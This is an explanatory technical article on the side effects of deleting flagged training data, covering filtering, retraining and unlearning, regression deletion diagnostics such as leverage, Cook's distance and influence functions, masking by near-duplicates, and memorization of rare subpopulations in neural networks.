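# Side effects of deleting flagged training data

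## What counts as a side effect of deleting training data?

Before training its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI deleted violent and sexual pictures from the training data. Test models trained on the remaining pictures sometimes produced fewer images of women than models trained on the full set. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes this bias as an unexpected side effect.

A machine-learning model learns its abilities and habits from its training data, so deleting examples is a fairly direct way to change what the model can do. Flagged data are the training examples that a rule, a classifier, a legal claim or a person's request marks for deletion. Each deletion has a target, such as sexual imagery, one author's novels or one customer's records. A side effect is any change in the model's behaviour on inputs outside that target, for better or worse. Ordinary pictures of women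 were outside the target of OpenAI's filter, so the drop in their number counts as a side effect.

### Who deletes data, and why

Developers filter training data for safety largely because it is hard to remove knowledge from a trained model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A user can switch off a filter on the model's answers or train away its refusals, but teaching the model dangerous knowledge it never acquired takes more work.

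Other deletions start with a legal claim. Copyright holders object to the use of their works, and privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA let people ask an organisation to erase their data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that erasing the database entry is not enough, because a model may have memorised the data and may leak them to an attacker.

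A single developer often acts on all these motives at once. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, lists safety filtering, filters that reduce personal information, compliance with websites' opt-out signals, the exclusion of certain sites using a US government list of piracy markets, and screening for material illegal under EU law. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters. It reports that the company filtered sexual and other "not safe for work" content out of the corpus, scrubbed sensitive personal information, and removed duplicates so that the model would memorize less. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions filters against unsafe text, personal data and recitation (the repetition of training text).

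Such reports contain little about the downsides of filtering. The passages on safety filtering for Beam and Gemma 4 don't give the share of data removed or include a comparison with a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single sentence on filtering. Casper and colleagues complain that gaps like these make it hard to compare filters. They also list as an open question whether filtering one domain can substantially change a model's capabilities in another.

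### Filtering, retraining and unlearning

Filtering means deleting flagged data before training the model. If a deletion request arrives after training, the developer can retrain, which means discarding the model and training a new one from scratch on the remaining data. The deleted examples form the forget set and the rest form the retain set. Let A be the training procedure, D the full data and S the forget set. The original model is A(D). Filtering and retraining both produce A(D∖S) and differ only in when the data are deleted.

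Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs too much, so researchers look for shortcuts, which they call unlearning. Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining. But even two training runs on identical data produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore call unlearning exact when the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models that never trained on the deleted data.

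Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts it so that it behaves roughly as if the data had been absent. One common method, gradient ascent, runs the usual training update in reverse on the forget set, which raises the model's error there. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the formal standard. Write U for the unlearned model. For every set R of possible models,

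Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ,

and the same must hold with U and A(D∖S) exchanged. The numbers ε and δ measure the slack. With both at zero the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact.

Bourtoule and colleagues made exact unlearning faster by changing how the model is trained. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each example influences only its own shard's model, so a deletion requires retraining only that model. Training adds each shard's data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last copy that precedes the deleted example. With 20 shards of 50 slices, SISA handled eight requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, with a loss of less than two percentage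 points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19.45 points, though starting from already trained weights cut the loss to about two. The accuracy loss occurs before anyone requests a deletion, and the average doesn't show which inputs it affects.

### The data's absence and the procedure's error

Suppose that a developer unlearns some data and the model then does worse on an unrelated topic. The absence of the data may be responsible, or the shortcut may be. Bringing in the retrained model separates the two:

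**(unlearned − original) = (retrained − original) + (unlearned − retrained)**

The original, retrained and unlearned scores are each model's score on a given input or group of inputs, averaged over training runs. The difference between the retrained and original scores is the effect of removing the data. The difference between the unlearned and retrained scores is the error of the unlearning procedure.

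In a hypothetical example, the original model answers 80% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, the retrained model 74% and the unlearned model 70%. Of the ten points the unlearned model loses, six come from the absence of the data and four from the unlearning procedure. If the unlearned model had scored 80%, a comparison with the original would have shown no loss. But it would still have scored six points above the retrained model, perhaps because some influence of the deleted data had survived. Filtering and exact unlearning have no procedural error under this accounting, so any side effect they have must come from the absence of the data.

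A change that retraining would also produce is not an error of unlearning, even if it is unwelcome. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) likewise reserve the term "collateral forgetting" for damage that retraining would have avoided. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) point out that comparing a model with the original shows how much it has changed, while comparing it with retrained models shows whether the change fits the deletion.

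Some work on language models compares the unlearned model only with the original. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures damage by how far the unlearned model's answers depart from the original model's wording. *PreUnlearn* (2026) divides perplexity (roughly, how badly a model predicts a text) after unlearning by perplexity before. Both measures combine the effect of losing the data with errors introduced by the unlearning algorithm, so they can't show whether a better algorithm would have helped. Comparing only with the original is understandable, since retraining a large language model without the deleted data for every test would be prohibitively expensive.

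### Benign data and useful lessons

The data's absence can itself do damage in two ways. One is over-removal, the deletion of benign examples along with the targeted content. Reflection AI found that standard quality filters for web text, at their usual settings, would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens (word fragments) in its curated web collections for science, code and mathematics, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. Those filters are designed to remove poor writing, not dangerous content, but a safety classifier can make the same kind of error when harmless text resembles its target. Casper and colleagues cite a recent safety filter that discarded many benign documents.

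Deleting flagged data can also remove useful information when every flag is correct. A pirated chemistry textbook infringes copyright, but it also teaches chemistry. OpenAI deleted near-duplicate pictures so that its image models would stop reproducing training images. These might include drawings of a clock at one, two and three o'clock, which would be correctly flagged as nearly identical but together could teach a model to tell the time. Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, and OpenAI worried that quality would suffer. It trained two models with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the reduced data. Human judges slightly preferred the model trained on less, which shows that a side effect can also be an improvement.

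An extra training run could measure over-removal and lost lessons separately. Let T be the rightly flagged examples and B the benign ones that went with them. Then

retrained − original = [A(D∖T) − A(D)] + [A(D∖(T∪B)) − A(D∖T)],

where each expression again stands for a score. The bracket with T alone gives the effect of losing the target data, including any useful lessons in them; the other bracket gives the effect of over-removal. The result depends somewhat on the order of the deletions. If T and B teach the same lesson, the model loses it only when the last of them goes, and that deletion gets all the blame.

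Sorting the deleted data into T and B is harder. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, annotators marked 76 sentences as practical how-to information worth keeping. One annotator wanted to keep a sentence because removing it would deprive people with a medical condition of health information. Such a sentence may be benign text caught by mistake or correctly flagged text that contains a useful lesson, depending on what the filter's rule targets.

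These side effects are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. Over-removal requires a narrower filter. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for its next image generator, which had more training data and less bias against images of women. If deletion removes useful lessons, the model needs substitute data from an unobjectionable source. Neither remedy fixes procedural error, which requires a better unlearning method or full retraining.

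### Which retrained model?

Retraining without the forget set is a clear reference only if the forget set contains everything that should be removed, and often it contains only a sample. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from a narrower sense of "unlearning", which removes the entire concept or behaviour that the examples represent.

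When a person asks for their records to be erased, the task is untraining, and the right reference is A(D∖S), the model trained without those records. That model may still predict some of the deleted records correctly, because it can generalise from similar records that stayed, so accuracy on the forget set alone doesn't prove whether untraining succeeded. A developer who has a few hundred examples of a dangerous capability and wants to remove it needs a different reference, a model that never trained on any example of the capability, including examples outside those few hundred.

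This choice determines what counts as a side effect. Poor performance on undeleted examples of the same kind is a side effect when data is deleted for privacy, but it is the intended result when data is deleted for safety. The reference is also harder to build for safety, since developers may be unable to list every example of a behaviour in their data.

### What a fair comparison needs

Average scores can hide large changes in a subpopulation, a subset of inputs that share a feature such as a dialect, a gender or a topic. Suppose 2% of the test questions are in one dialect and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%. This alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Dolgova and Stich found a similarly uneven pattern with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After approximate unlearning of the nines, accuracy relative to retraining fell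 most on the digits that the network represented most like nines. In language models, *PreUnlearn* found that perplexity rose far more on some texts than on average, especially after gradient ascent.

Effects of training length can also be mistaken for effects of deletion. A filtered dataset is smaller, so a single pass through it takes fewer training steps. If the developer fixes the number of steps instead, the model repeats the remaining examples more often, so no design holds both steps and repetition constant. A sensible comparison matches the total amount of training and reports how much repetition that involved. Reflection AI runs its data experiments at a fixed number of training tokens per active parameter. It also shrinks the data for its small trial models so that they repeat each source about as often as the full-size model will.

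Even with matched training, a model may do worse because it has less varied data to learn from. The control for this is a random deletion of the same size. If deleting a random 5% of a corpus lowers a test score by half a point, and a filter that deletes 5% lowers it by the same amount, the drop is not specific to the content the filter removed. Reflection AI uses a similar baseline, though for text quality rather than model behaviour. Its score for filters divides the gain in average document quality by the fraction of tokens removed, so random removal scores zero on average.

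A fair comparison also needs several training seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. Yong and colleagues trained ten image classifiers without one class of pictures, changing only the seed, and compared the networks' internal representations of the missing class on an index where 1 is a perfect match. The retrained models averaged just 0.800 when compared with one another, so the researchers counted an unlearning method as inconsistent with retraining only if its score fell outside the range found among retrained models in at least 95% of resampled comparisons.

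Reflection AI likewise treats a change of less than 5% in compute efficiency (how much computing a model needs to reach a given error) as something that may be noise from seeds and sampling. Results for small groups are even noisier because they average over fewer test inputs. A claim about one rare dialect therefore needs more runs or more test questions than a claim about the whole test set.

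## How does deleting examples change predictions on other inputs in a regression?

For linear regression, an exact formula gives the change in the prediction at any other input after a deletion, using only the fitted model and the training data, without refitting. Ordinary least squares also has a single solution (as long as no feature is redundant), so there is no noise from random seeds and no error from an unlearning procedure.

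### One deleted example

A linear regression predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of an input's features. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs and whose p columns are the features. Let x_i be the features of example i, and let a prime mark a transpose. Least squares picks the weights θ that minimise the sum of squared errors, which gives θ = (X′X)⁻¹X′y. The fitted values are then Xθ = Hy, where

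**H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′**

is the hat matrix. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to the statistician John Tukey. Multiplying y by H gives the fitted values, which statisticians write as a y with a hat on it.

The entry h_ij is the amount by which the fitted value for example i rises when the outcome of example j rises by one. The diagonal entry h_ii, called the leverage of example i, is therefore the effect of that example's outcome on its own fitted value. Leverage depends only on the inputs, lies between 0 and 1, and averages p/n over the training set. As a rule of thumb, Hoaglin and Welsch pay particular attention to examples with more than twice the average leverage. If an example has a leverage of 1, the model fits it exactly, whatever its outcome, because one parameter is in effect used only for that example.

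The formula also needs the residual, e_i = y_i − x_i′θ, which is the part of the outcome that the model fails to fit. Now delete example i and refit, and call the new weights θ₋. If example i came back with its outcome placed exactly on the refitted line, the line would not move, since a point with no error adds nothing to the sum of squares. Deleting the example is therefore equivalent to keeping it and moving its outcome from y_i to x_i′θ₋. The distance moved, d_i = y_i − x_i′θ₋, is the error on example i of a model that never trained on it. Least squares responds linearly to outcomes, so θ₋ = θ − (X′X)⁻¹x_i d_i. Applying this at x_i itself gives d_i = e_i + h_ii d_i, and hence d_i = e_i/(1 − h_ii). For any query input x_q, inside or outside the training set,

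**change in prediction at x_q = −x_q′(X′X)⁻¹x_i · e_i/(1 − h_ii).**

The factor x_q′(X′X)⁻¹x_i is large when the query and the deleted example point the same way in feature space, especially in a direction where the rest of the data is sparse. If it is zero, the deletion doesn't change the prediction at x_q, however badly the model fitted the deleted example. The residual e_i is the gap between the deleted example's label and the original model's prediction for it. Dividing by 1 − h_ii corrects for leverage, because a high-leverage example pulls the fit towards itself, which makes its residual smaller than if the model had been fitted without it.

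Suppose we fit y = θx, a line through the origin, to ten examples at (1, 1) and one flagged example at (10, 20). The sum of x² is 110 and the sum of xy is 210, so θ = 210/110 = 1.909. The flagged example has leverage 100/110 = 0.909 and a residual of 20 − 19.09 = 0.909. The other ten have residuals of the same size, so a check for large residuals would not single it out. But a model fitted to only the other ten would make an error of 0.909/(1 − 0.909) = 10 on it. Deleting the flagged example lowers θ by 10 × 10/110 = 0.909, to exactly 1.

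Deleting the flagged example lowers the predictions for the ten retained examples from 1.909 to 1, which matches their true outcomes. At x = 10, the prediction falls from 19.09 to 10, which would be much less accurate if outcomes there really are close to 20. Gradient ascent on the flagged example would also lower θ, but nothing in the procedure would stop it at 1.

If the flagged example had been at (10, 10), its residual would have been zero and deleting it would have left θ at 1. Even so, as Hoaglin and Welsch note, extreme inputs often carry the most information about a coefficient, and omitting one makes the estimate less precise. The variance of θ here is the noise variance divided by the sum of x², which drops from 110 to 10. With noisy outcomes, the standard error would be 3.3 times as large after the deletion. Someone comparing one original model with one retrained model could easily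 miss this loss of precision.

In a regression with more than one feature, deleting a single example can raise some predictions and lower others. Hoaglin and Welsch use data on ten wooden beams to predict strength from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 has the highest leverage, 0.604, because its combination of gravity and moisture is unusual, although neither value is extreme. Deleting beam 4 changes its own predicted strength by 0.26, while deleting beam 6 changes its own by only 0.08, even though beam 6 has a larger residual (0.450, compared with −0.167 for beam 4). The published hat matrix implies that deleting beam 4 also raises the prediction for beam 9 by about 0.12, lowers beam 1's by about as much, and changes beam 8's by less than 0.01.

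### Cook's distance and DFFITS

Statisticians worked out these formulas to find data points that distort a fit, and they wanted one number per point. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed

**D_i = (θ₋ − θ)′X′X(θ₋ − θ) / (p s²),**

where s² is the estimated variance of the errors. The numerator is the sum, over all training inputs, of the squared change in the prediction. Cook's distance therefore measures the total disturbance that a deletion causes across the training set, relative to the noise. It also equals (t_i²/p) · h_ii/(1 − h_ii), where t_i is the residual divided by its standard error.

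Different kinds of examples can have the same distance. Deleting an example with leverage 0.9 and a t_i of 1 changes the fit about as much as deleting one with leverage 0.25 and a t_i of 5.2, though only the second looks like an outlier. In a set of employment figures for 1947 to 1962, Cook found that 1951 had the largest distance, although 1956 had the largest t_i and 1962 the highest leverage.

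Cook judged whether a distance was large by comparing it with the confidence region for the weights, which is the set of values consistent with the data at a given confidence level. Ideally, each deletion would leave the estimate well inside the 10% region. In the ten-plus-one example, the distance is 100, which is outside even the 99.9% region, whose edge is at about 21.

DFFITS is a close relative. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, took the change in the deleted example's own prediction, h_ii e_i/(1 − h_ii), and divided it by an estimate of that prediction's standard error. They estimated the noise from a fit without the example, so that an outlier could not inflate the yardstick used to judge it. Apart from that choice, the square of DFFITS is p times Cook's distance. (In the ten-plus-one example DFFITS is infinite, because the ten retained points fit perfectly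 and leave no noise to divide by.)

DFFITS measures only the change in the deleted example's own prediction, but a result in Cook's paper relates it to the change at every other input. The squared change in the prediction at x_q, divided by the estimated variance of that prediction, equals p·D_i·ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the predictions at x_q and x_i. Since ρ² cannot exceed 1, this scaled change is never larger than at the deleted example. So if deleting one flagged example barely changes the model's prediction on it, relative to that prediction's uncertainty, the deletion barely changes any other prediction relative to its own uncertainty. The unscaled change can still be larger at more extreme inputs. In the ten-plus-one example, the prediction falls by 9.1 at x = 10 and by 91 at x = 100.

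### Deleting a group

Filters and legal claims usually remove many examples at once. For a deleted group S, let X_S hold its inputs, e_S its residuals, and H_SS the block of the hat matrix for its members. The argument about moving outcomes onto the refitted line works for the whole group together and gives

**change in prediction at x_q = −x_q′(X′X)⁻¹X_S′(I − H_SS)⁻¹e_S.**

When a group is deleted, the inverse of I − H_SS replaces 1/(1 − h_ii), where I is the identity matrix. Its off-diagonal entries describe how the group's members affect one another's fit, so the effect of deleting the group generally differs from the sum of the effects of deleting each member separately.

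Suppose the training set contains two copies of the flagged example at (10, 20), so θ = 410/210 = 1.952. Deleting one copy lowers θ by 0.043, because the other copy keeps the line close to where it was. Deleting both lowers θ by 0.952, which is 11 times the sum of the two single effects. Statisticians use the term masking when one influential example hides the influence of another in this way.

Leverage is a poor warning sign here because copies of an example share it. An example that appears r times can have a leverage of at most 1/r. Each of the two copies has leverage 0.476, about half that of the lone flagged example. Welsch and Kuh derived how deleting one example changes another's leverage, h_ii. The deletion multiplies 1 − h_ii by 1 − c², where c is the correlation between the two examples' residuals. For the two copies, c is −0.909, so deleting one raises the other's leverage from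 0.476 to 0.909. Welsch and Kuh suggested looking for strongly correlated residuals as a clue to hidden groups.

Near-copies are not rare in training data, as OpenAI's deduplication showed. Deleting one document at a time from a cluster of similar ones may show no effect for any of them, even if deleting the whole cluster could change the model a great deal. Masking also makes it hard to divide responsibility for an effect between copies. Deleting the first copy causes a drop of 0.043 and deleting the second causes a drop of 0.909, though the two are identical.

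When flagged examples pull the fit in opposite directions, a filter that misses some of them can change predictions much more than one that catches them all. Suppose the flagged examples are at (10, 20) and (10, 0), alongside the ten at (1, 1). Their effects cancel, so the slope θ is 1, and deleting both leaves it at 1. Deleting only the first lowers θ to 0.091, and deleting only the second raises it to 1.909.

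### Shared and separate parameters

Whether a deletion in one group of people or texts affects another depends on how the model ties the groups together. A regression can treat groups differently through indicator variables, features equal to 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the flagged example at (10, 20) belongs to group A and the ten at (1, 1) to group B. Multiplying x by each group's indicator gives every group its own slope:

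y = θ_A · (x if in A) + θ_B · (x if in B).

Every row from group A has a zero in B's column, and every row from group B has a zero in A's column. X′X is therefore diagonal, and the alignment between any member of A and any member of B is zero. The slope for B stays at 1 after the deletion, whereas the same deletion nearly halved the predictions for B when the groups shared a single slope. The deletion harms only A, because the flagged example had leverage 1 and no data remain to determine θ_A without it.

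Many models lie in between. Give each group its own intercept but let them share a slope. For an example i in A and a query q in B, the alignment is then

(x_i − mean of x in A)(x_q − mean of x in B) / W,

where W is the sum of all squared deviations of x from the group means. Deleting an example from A can change the shared slope and so tilt the predictions for B. The tilt pivots on B's mean, raising predictions on one side and lowering them on the other, so B's average prediction doesn't change at all. An audit that tracked only the average score of group B would report no side effect.

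The groups can also share a slope partially. Suppose both groups use a common slope θ, group A adds an extra slope γ, and the training loss includes a penalty of λγ² to discourage a large γ. With no penalty, the groups are fully separate. Deleting the same flagged example from the same data lowers B's slope by 0.09 when λ = 1, by 0.48 when λ = 10, and by 0.83 when λ = 100, which is close to the 0.909 of the fully shared model.

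Groups with nothing obvious in common can affect each other too. Hoaglin and Welsch worked out the hat matrix for a table with one observation per cell, where the model adds a row effect to a column effect. Every cell has some influence on every other. For example, in a table of average test scores for five dialects on five topics, deleting one cell whose score is 8 points above its fitted value lowers the fitted scores for the same dialect on other topics, and for other dialects on the same topic, by 2 points each. The fitted scores for the 16 cells that share neither the dialect nor the topic rise by half a point each.

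### Influence functions

Most models have no exact formula for the effect of deleting examples. Even logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, lacks one. Influence functions approximate this effect, and statisticians have used them since the 1970s. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), their modern use in machine learning began with Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

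The method treats deletion as a gradual loss of weight. Each training example starts with weight 1 in the training loss. Calculus gives the rate at which the model changes when the examples in S begin to lose weight, and the method assumes that this rate holds all the way down to zero. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the prediction or the error at x_q. Let ∇f and ∇ℓ_i be the gradients of f and of example i's loss with respect to the parameters, and let K be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. The estimated effect of deleting S is

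**∇f′ K⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ_i, summed over the examples in S.**

Inverting K once is enough to estimate the effect of any deletion. When f is a prediction or a test error, the estimate for deleting a group of examples is the sum of the estimates for deleting each one.

For least squares, the influence-function estimate of the change in the prediction at x_q is −x_q′(X′X)⁻¹x_i e_i. This is the exact formula without the division by 1 − h_ii, so it is nearly right for examples with low leverage. For the lone flagged example, it gives a fall in θ of 0.083, when the true fall is 0.909. Welsch and Kuh had already compared the rates of change at full weight and at zero weight in 1977. At full weight, the rate is the influence-function estimate. At zero weight, it is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − h_ii)², which is 121 for the flagged example. Most of the fall in θ therefore happens as the weight nears zero. Cutting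 the flagged example's weight by 90% lowers θ only from 1.909 to 1.5, while deleting the example lowers it to 1.

| Fall in θ when the flagged data go | One flagged example | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.083 | 0.045 |
| Sum of exact single deletions | 0.909 | 0.087 |
| Exact joint deletion | 0.909 | 0.952 |

With the second copy present, the influence estimate shrinks even though the true effect grows.

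The approximation works better on real data than in this example. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make it fail. They trained logistic regressions (or the multi-class version) on five datasets, covering hospital readmission, spam, two image tasks and relations between chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each holding between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. In most groups, the members were chosen because they shared a feature value, belonged to one cluster or had a similar influence on a test example. They then retrained without each group. The estimated and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order. However, the estimates were often far from the actual size of the effect, and usually too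 small.

They attribute much of the error to the leverage problem. A Newton step, which recomputes the curvature after removing the group, predicted the actual effects well on most of the data. For m copies of a single example, the influence estimate is smaller than the Newton step by a factor of 1/(1 − m·h), with a curvature-weighted version of leverage in place of h. In the two-copy regression the corresponding factor is 21. The factor is largest when few of the remaining examples lie in the direction of the removed group, so influence functions understate the effect most when a deletion removes nearly all the examples of one kind. If the factor is similar for all the groups, the ranking of their effects is preserved. Koh and colleagues also built artificial data on which the ranking was wrong, and on some of it the estimate had the wrong sign.

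They also found cases where the effects of natural groups differed across the test data. In the chemical-disease task, simple hand-written rules labelled the training examples, and each rule gave only positive or only negative labels. Removing the examples from a rule that covered many cases shifted the balance of the classes, which improved performance on one class and reduced it on the other. In a language task that involved judging whether two sentences agree, they examined individual crowdworkers' contributions. Workers' examples helped on some genres of text and hurt on others, and the number of examples a worker had written did not predict the effect.

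### Searching for the most damaging small deletion

Koh and colleagues estimated the effect of deleting a given group of examples. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, searched for the small group whose deletion would most change a study's conclusion. Testing every group is impractical, since there are more than a billion ways to drop four examples from 400, and at one second per fit they would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead compute an influence score for each example and drop the examples with the highest scores. Refitting once without those examples gives the true effect of that deletion. If the refit changes the conclusion, the study is sensitive to deleting those examples, even though the search that found them was approximate.

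In a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households, a regression of business profit on access to credit estimated an effect of −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household, which had an influence score of 4.95, changed the estimate to 0.40. Removing 15 households changed it to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant and opposite in sign to the original estimate.

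The sensitivity came from extreme residuals and had little to do with leverage, because in a regression on a single treatment indicator, all households in the same arm of the trial have the same tiny leverage. Deleting the one household reduced the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19. Low leverage also explains why the approximation was so accurate here. It gave −4.55 + 4.95 = 0.40, the same value as the refit.

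More data doesn't remove this kind of sensitivity. Broderick and colleagues show that the estimated worst-case change from dropping a share α of the data is at most √(α(1 − α)) times a noise term, and that noise term divided by √n is roughly the ordinary standard error. With 10,000 examples and α = 1%, the limit is about ten standard errors, whereas deleting a random 1% would typically move the estimate by about a tenth of a standard error. A filter's deletions are neither random nor chosen to maximize the change, so their effect should normally lie between those two figures.

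Such sensitivity is common but far from universal. Some of the economic results that Broderick and colleagues examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) applied the method to gene activity in gut cells from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis. They found thousands of genes whose results would flip if less than 1% of the cells were dropped, including hundreds whose results would flip if a single cell were dropped.

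A developer could use a search like this to check that a filter won't reverse a result, because if no set of 1% of the data can reverse it, no filter that deletes 1% can either. But the search can miss sets that exist. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 1,000 points drawn around a line with slope −1 and one outlier at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). The outlier alone turns the fitted slope to nearly +1. The fitted line passes so close to the outlier that the outlier's residual and influence score are both nearly zero, so the search dropped one of the ordinary points instead and wrongly classified the positive slope as safe from reversal.

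Replacing influence scores with exact single deletions solves that case, but not masking. Huang and colleagues replaced the lone outlier with a distant cluster of ten points. The slope was 0.52 on the full data and −0.99 without the cluster. When used to pick the worst ten points to drop, both methods chose a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones. Dropping these did not change the slope's sign, even after a refit. The researchers also proved that two neighbouring outliers can mask each other completely. As the pair moves further out, the sum of their exact single effects goes to zero, but their joint effect does not.

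The same failure occurred with real data on two genes in the mouse visual cortex, where dropping 172 of 65,539 points (0.26%) changes the slope from 0.536 to −0.003. Both methods could drop up to 656 points but found no set that would change the sign. More than 99% of the predictor gene's values were zero, so the slope depended on a few hundred points far from the rest.

A greedy search, which deletes one example at a time and refits before choosing the next, passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests, though other researchers have constructed data on which it fails. Refitting helps because deleting one of two identical outliers reveals the other's effect, which rises from 0.043 to 0.909 in the earlier example. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that it finds the best pair to delete under certain conditions, including that the most influential single example belongs to that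 pair. On a simulated dataset of 75,000 examples and 50 features, the greedy search took about 75 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the plain influence search. Repeated refitting is practical for a regression, but not for a model that takes weeks to train.

### Correcting the estimate for interactions

Newer methods try to improve group estimates without refitting. *Rescaled Influence Functions* adds up a separate Newton step for each deleted example. A single Newton step is exact for least squares, so the method restores the division by 1 − h_ii and gives the exact change for the lone flagged example. It still doesn't account for how deleting one example changes the effect of deleting another. For the two copies, it would predict a fall of 0.087, the sum of the exact changes from deleting each copy alone.

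*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of deleted examples. The usual estimate treats the quantity of interest f as linear in the parameters. This version also includes the curvature of f, so two examples interact when they shift the parameters in directions that affect f in similar ways. The full correction is ½u′K_f u, where u is the summed influence estimate of the parameter shift and K_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f.

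They tested the new estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. In each, they removed groups of similar examples and retrained from scratch to measure the true change in test error. The new estimate ranked the groups most accurately in every setting, raising the rank correlation by as much as 0.67. On the harder combinations, ordinary influence functions had a correlation near zero, so the high correlations that Koh and colleagues found for logistic regression may not hold for neural networks.

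Heo and colleagues also used the correction to choose fine-tuning examples for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. The resulting model averaged 66.9 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for ordinary influence scores. Ordinary scores tend to pick many similar examples, each of which looks valuable alone. This redundancy is the same effect as masking, but it appears when adding examples instead of deleting them. The first copy of the flagged example raises θ by 0.909, and the second adds only 0.043.

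However, the correction does not help with masking in a regression. If f is the prediction of a linear model, it has no curvature, so the added term is zero. If f is the error at a retained example, the term can be nonzero, but it does not fix the source of the mistake. In the two-copy regression, for example, deleting both copies lowers half the squared error at (1, 1) from 0.454 to 0. Ordinary influence predicts a fall of 0.043, and the interaction term reduces the predicted fall to 0.042. The prediction is wrong because the estimated parameter shift is 21 times too small, and Heo and colleagues leave that estimate unchanged. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues does refine the parameter shift, but it was unstable in Heo and colleagues' tests.

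The exact group formula avoids both weaknesses, and for least squares it takes little computation because deleting k examples only requires inverting a k × k matrix. For other models, the nearest equivalent is the Newton step for the whole group, which requires a new inverse of the curvature matrix for each group. In a large neural network, computing even one such inverse exactly takes too much computation, so attribution methods use rougher approximations.

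## Why can rare groups lose more than their share?

In a regression, deleting an example changes predictions most where few similar examples remain, and leverage measures this effect directly. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers have trained thousands of them and found that predictions on rare kinds of input are similarly sensitive to deletions, at least in image classifiers.

### Memorization in the long tail

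Vitaly Feldman proposed an explanation in 2019, known as the long-tail theory. It treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. Most negative film reviews, for example, are full of negative phrases, but a few praise a film's premise at length before calling the result inept. The theory assumes that subpopulations differ so much that a model can't be accurate on one without having seen any of its members. If the training data contain only one member, the model has to memorize that example's label, because nothing else in the data would predict it. Memorizing the label then helps the model classify other members of the same subpopulation.

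A model that memorizes valuable lone examples of rare kinds will also memorize worthless outliers and labelling mistakes, because the training algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

Deletion is risky for rare subpopulations because it can remove them entirely. Suppose a filter deletes a random 10% of the data. A subpopulation with one example has a 10% chance of disappearing, and one with two examples has a 1% chance, while one with a thousand examples is virtually certain to survive.

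Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They defined the memorization of a training example as

**Pr[correct on the example after training on all the data] − Pr[correct on it after training on everything else],**

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score of 1 means that models always get the example right if they trained on it and never otherwise. Measuring the same difference on a test example gives the training example's influence on that test example.

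Estimating these scores directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so about 70% of the models were trained with any given example and the rest without it. Comparing these two groups for each example let them score the whole dataset with the same models. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes.

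On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. Random removal does less damage because it mostly removes easy pictures that the remaining data can replace. The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorized examples include mislabelled pictures and other outliers that contribute little to accuracy.

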